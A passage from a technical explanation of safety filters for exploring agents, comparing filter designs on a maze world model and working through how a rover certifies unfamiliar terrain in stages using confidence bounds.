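| A latent trained for prediction and safety | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| A separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 7% |

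The first two columns of results cover the 109 runs in which the goal was reachable, and the last covers all 150. With the separate network, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. There were more collisions than with the other filters, perhaps because the ball travelled further. So a filter with better features can refuse less at the same calibrated error rate, although Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model.

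Even with better features, an agent that has to explore cannot refuse every unfamiliar state, because it would then collect data only in familiar states and the set of familiar states would never grow. Seo and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty score as a reward for exploration, so that the agent seeks out the states their filter now avoids. SPO-LF's ETSE combines exploration with avoidance by sending the agent to uncertain cells only if they are certified. Certified cells can include somewhat unfamiliar ones if their estimated safety is high.

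This lets a rover approach new ground in stages. The rover that had driven only on flat, bright ground could not enter a flat, dark cell with φ = (0.8, 0). But it could enter cells with φ = (0.7, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.7), where the lower end of the interval is 0.36. Five visits to each raise the lower end from 0.17 to 0.38 for cells with φ = (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). After 15 visits to each of these, the lower end for the flat, dark cell reaches 0.31, and the rover may enter it.

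That takes 40 visits if the estimates stay the same. A rover that kept to the kinds of ground it already knew would need about 180, and one that returned only to cells with φ = (0.6, 0.6) would never get there. The stages also require ground that looks intermediate. Where bright rock directly borders black sand, there may be none, and the rover would need measurements from a scout or another site before it could cross.
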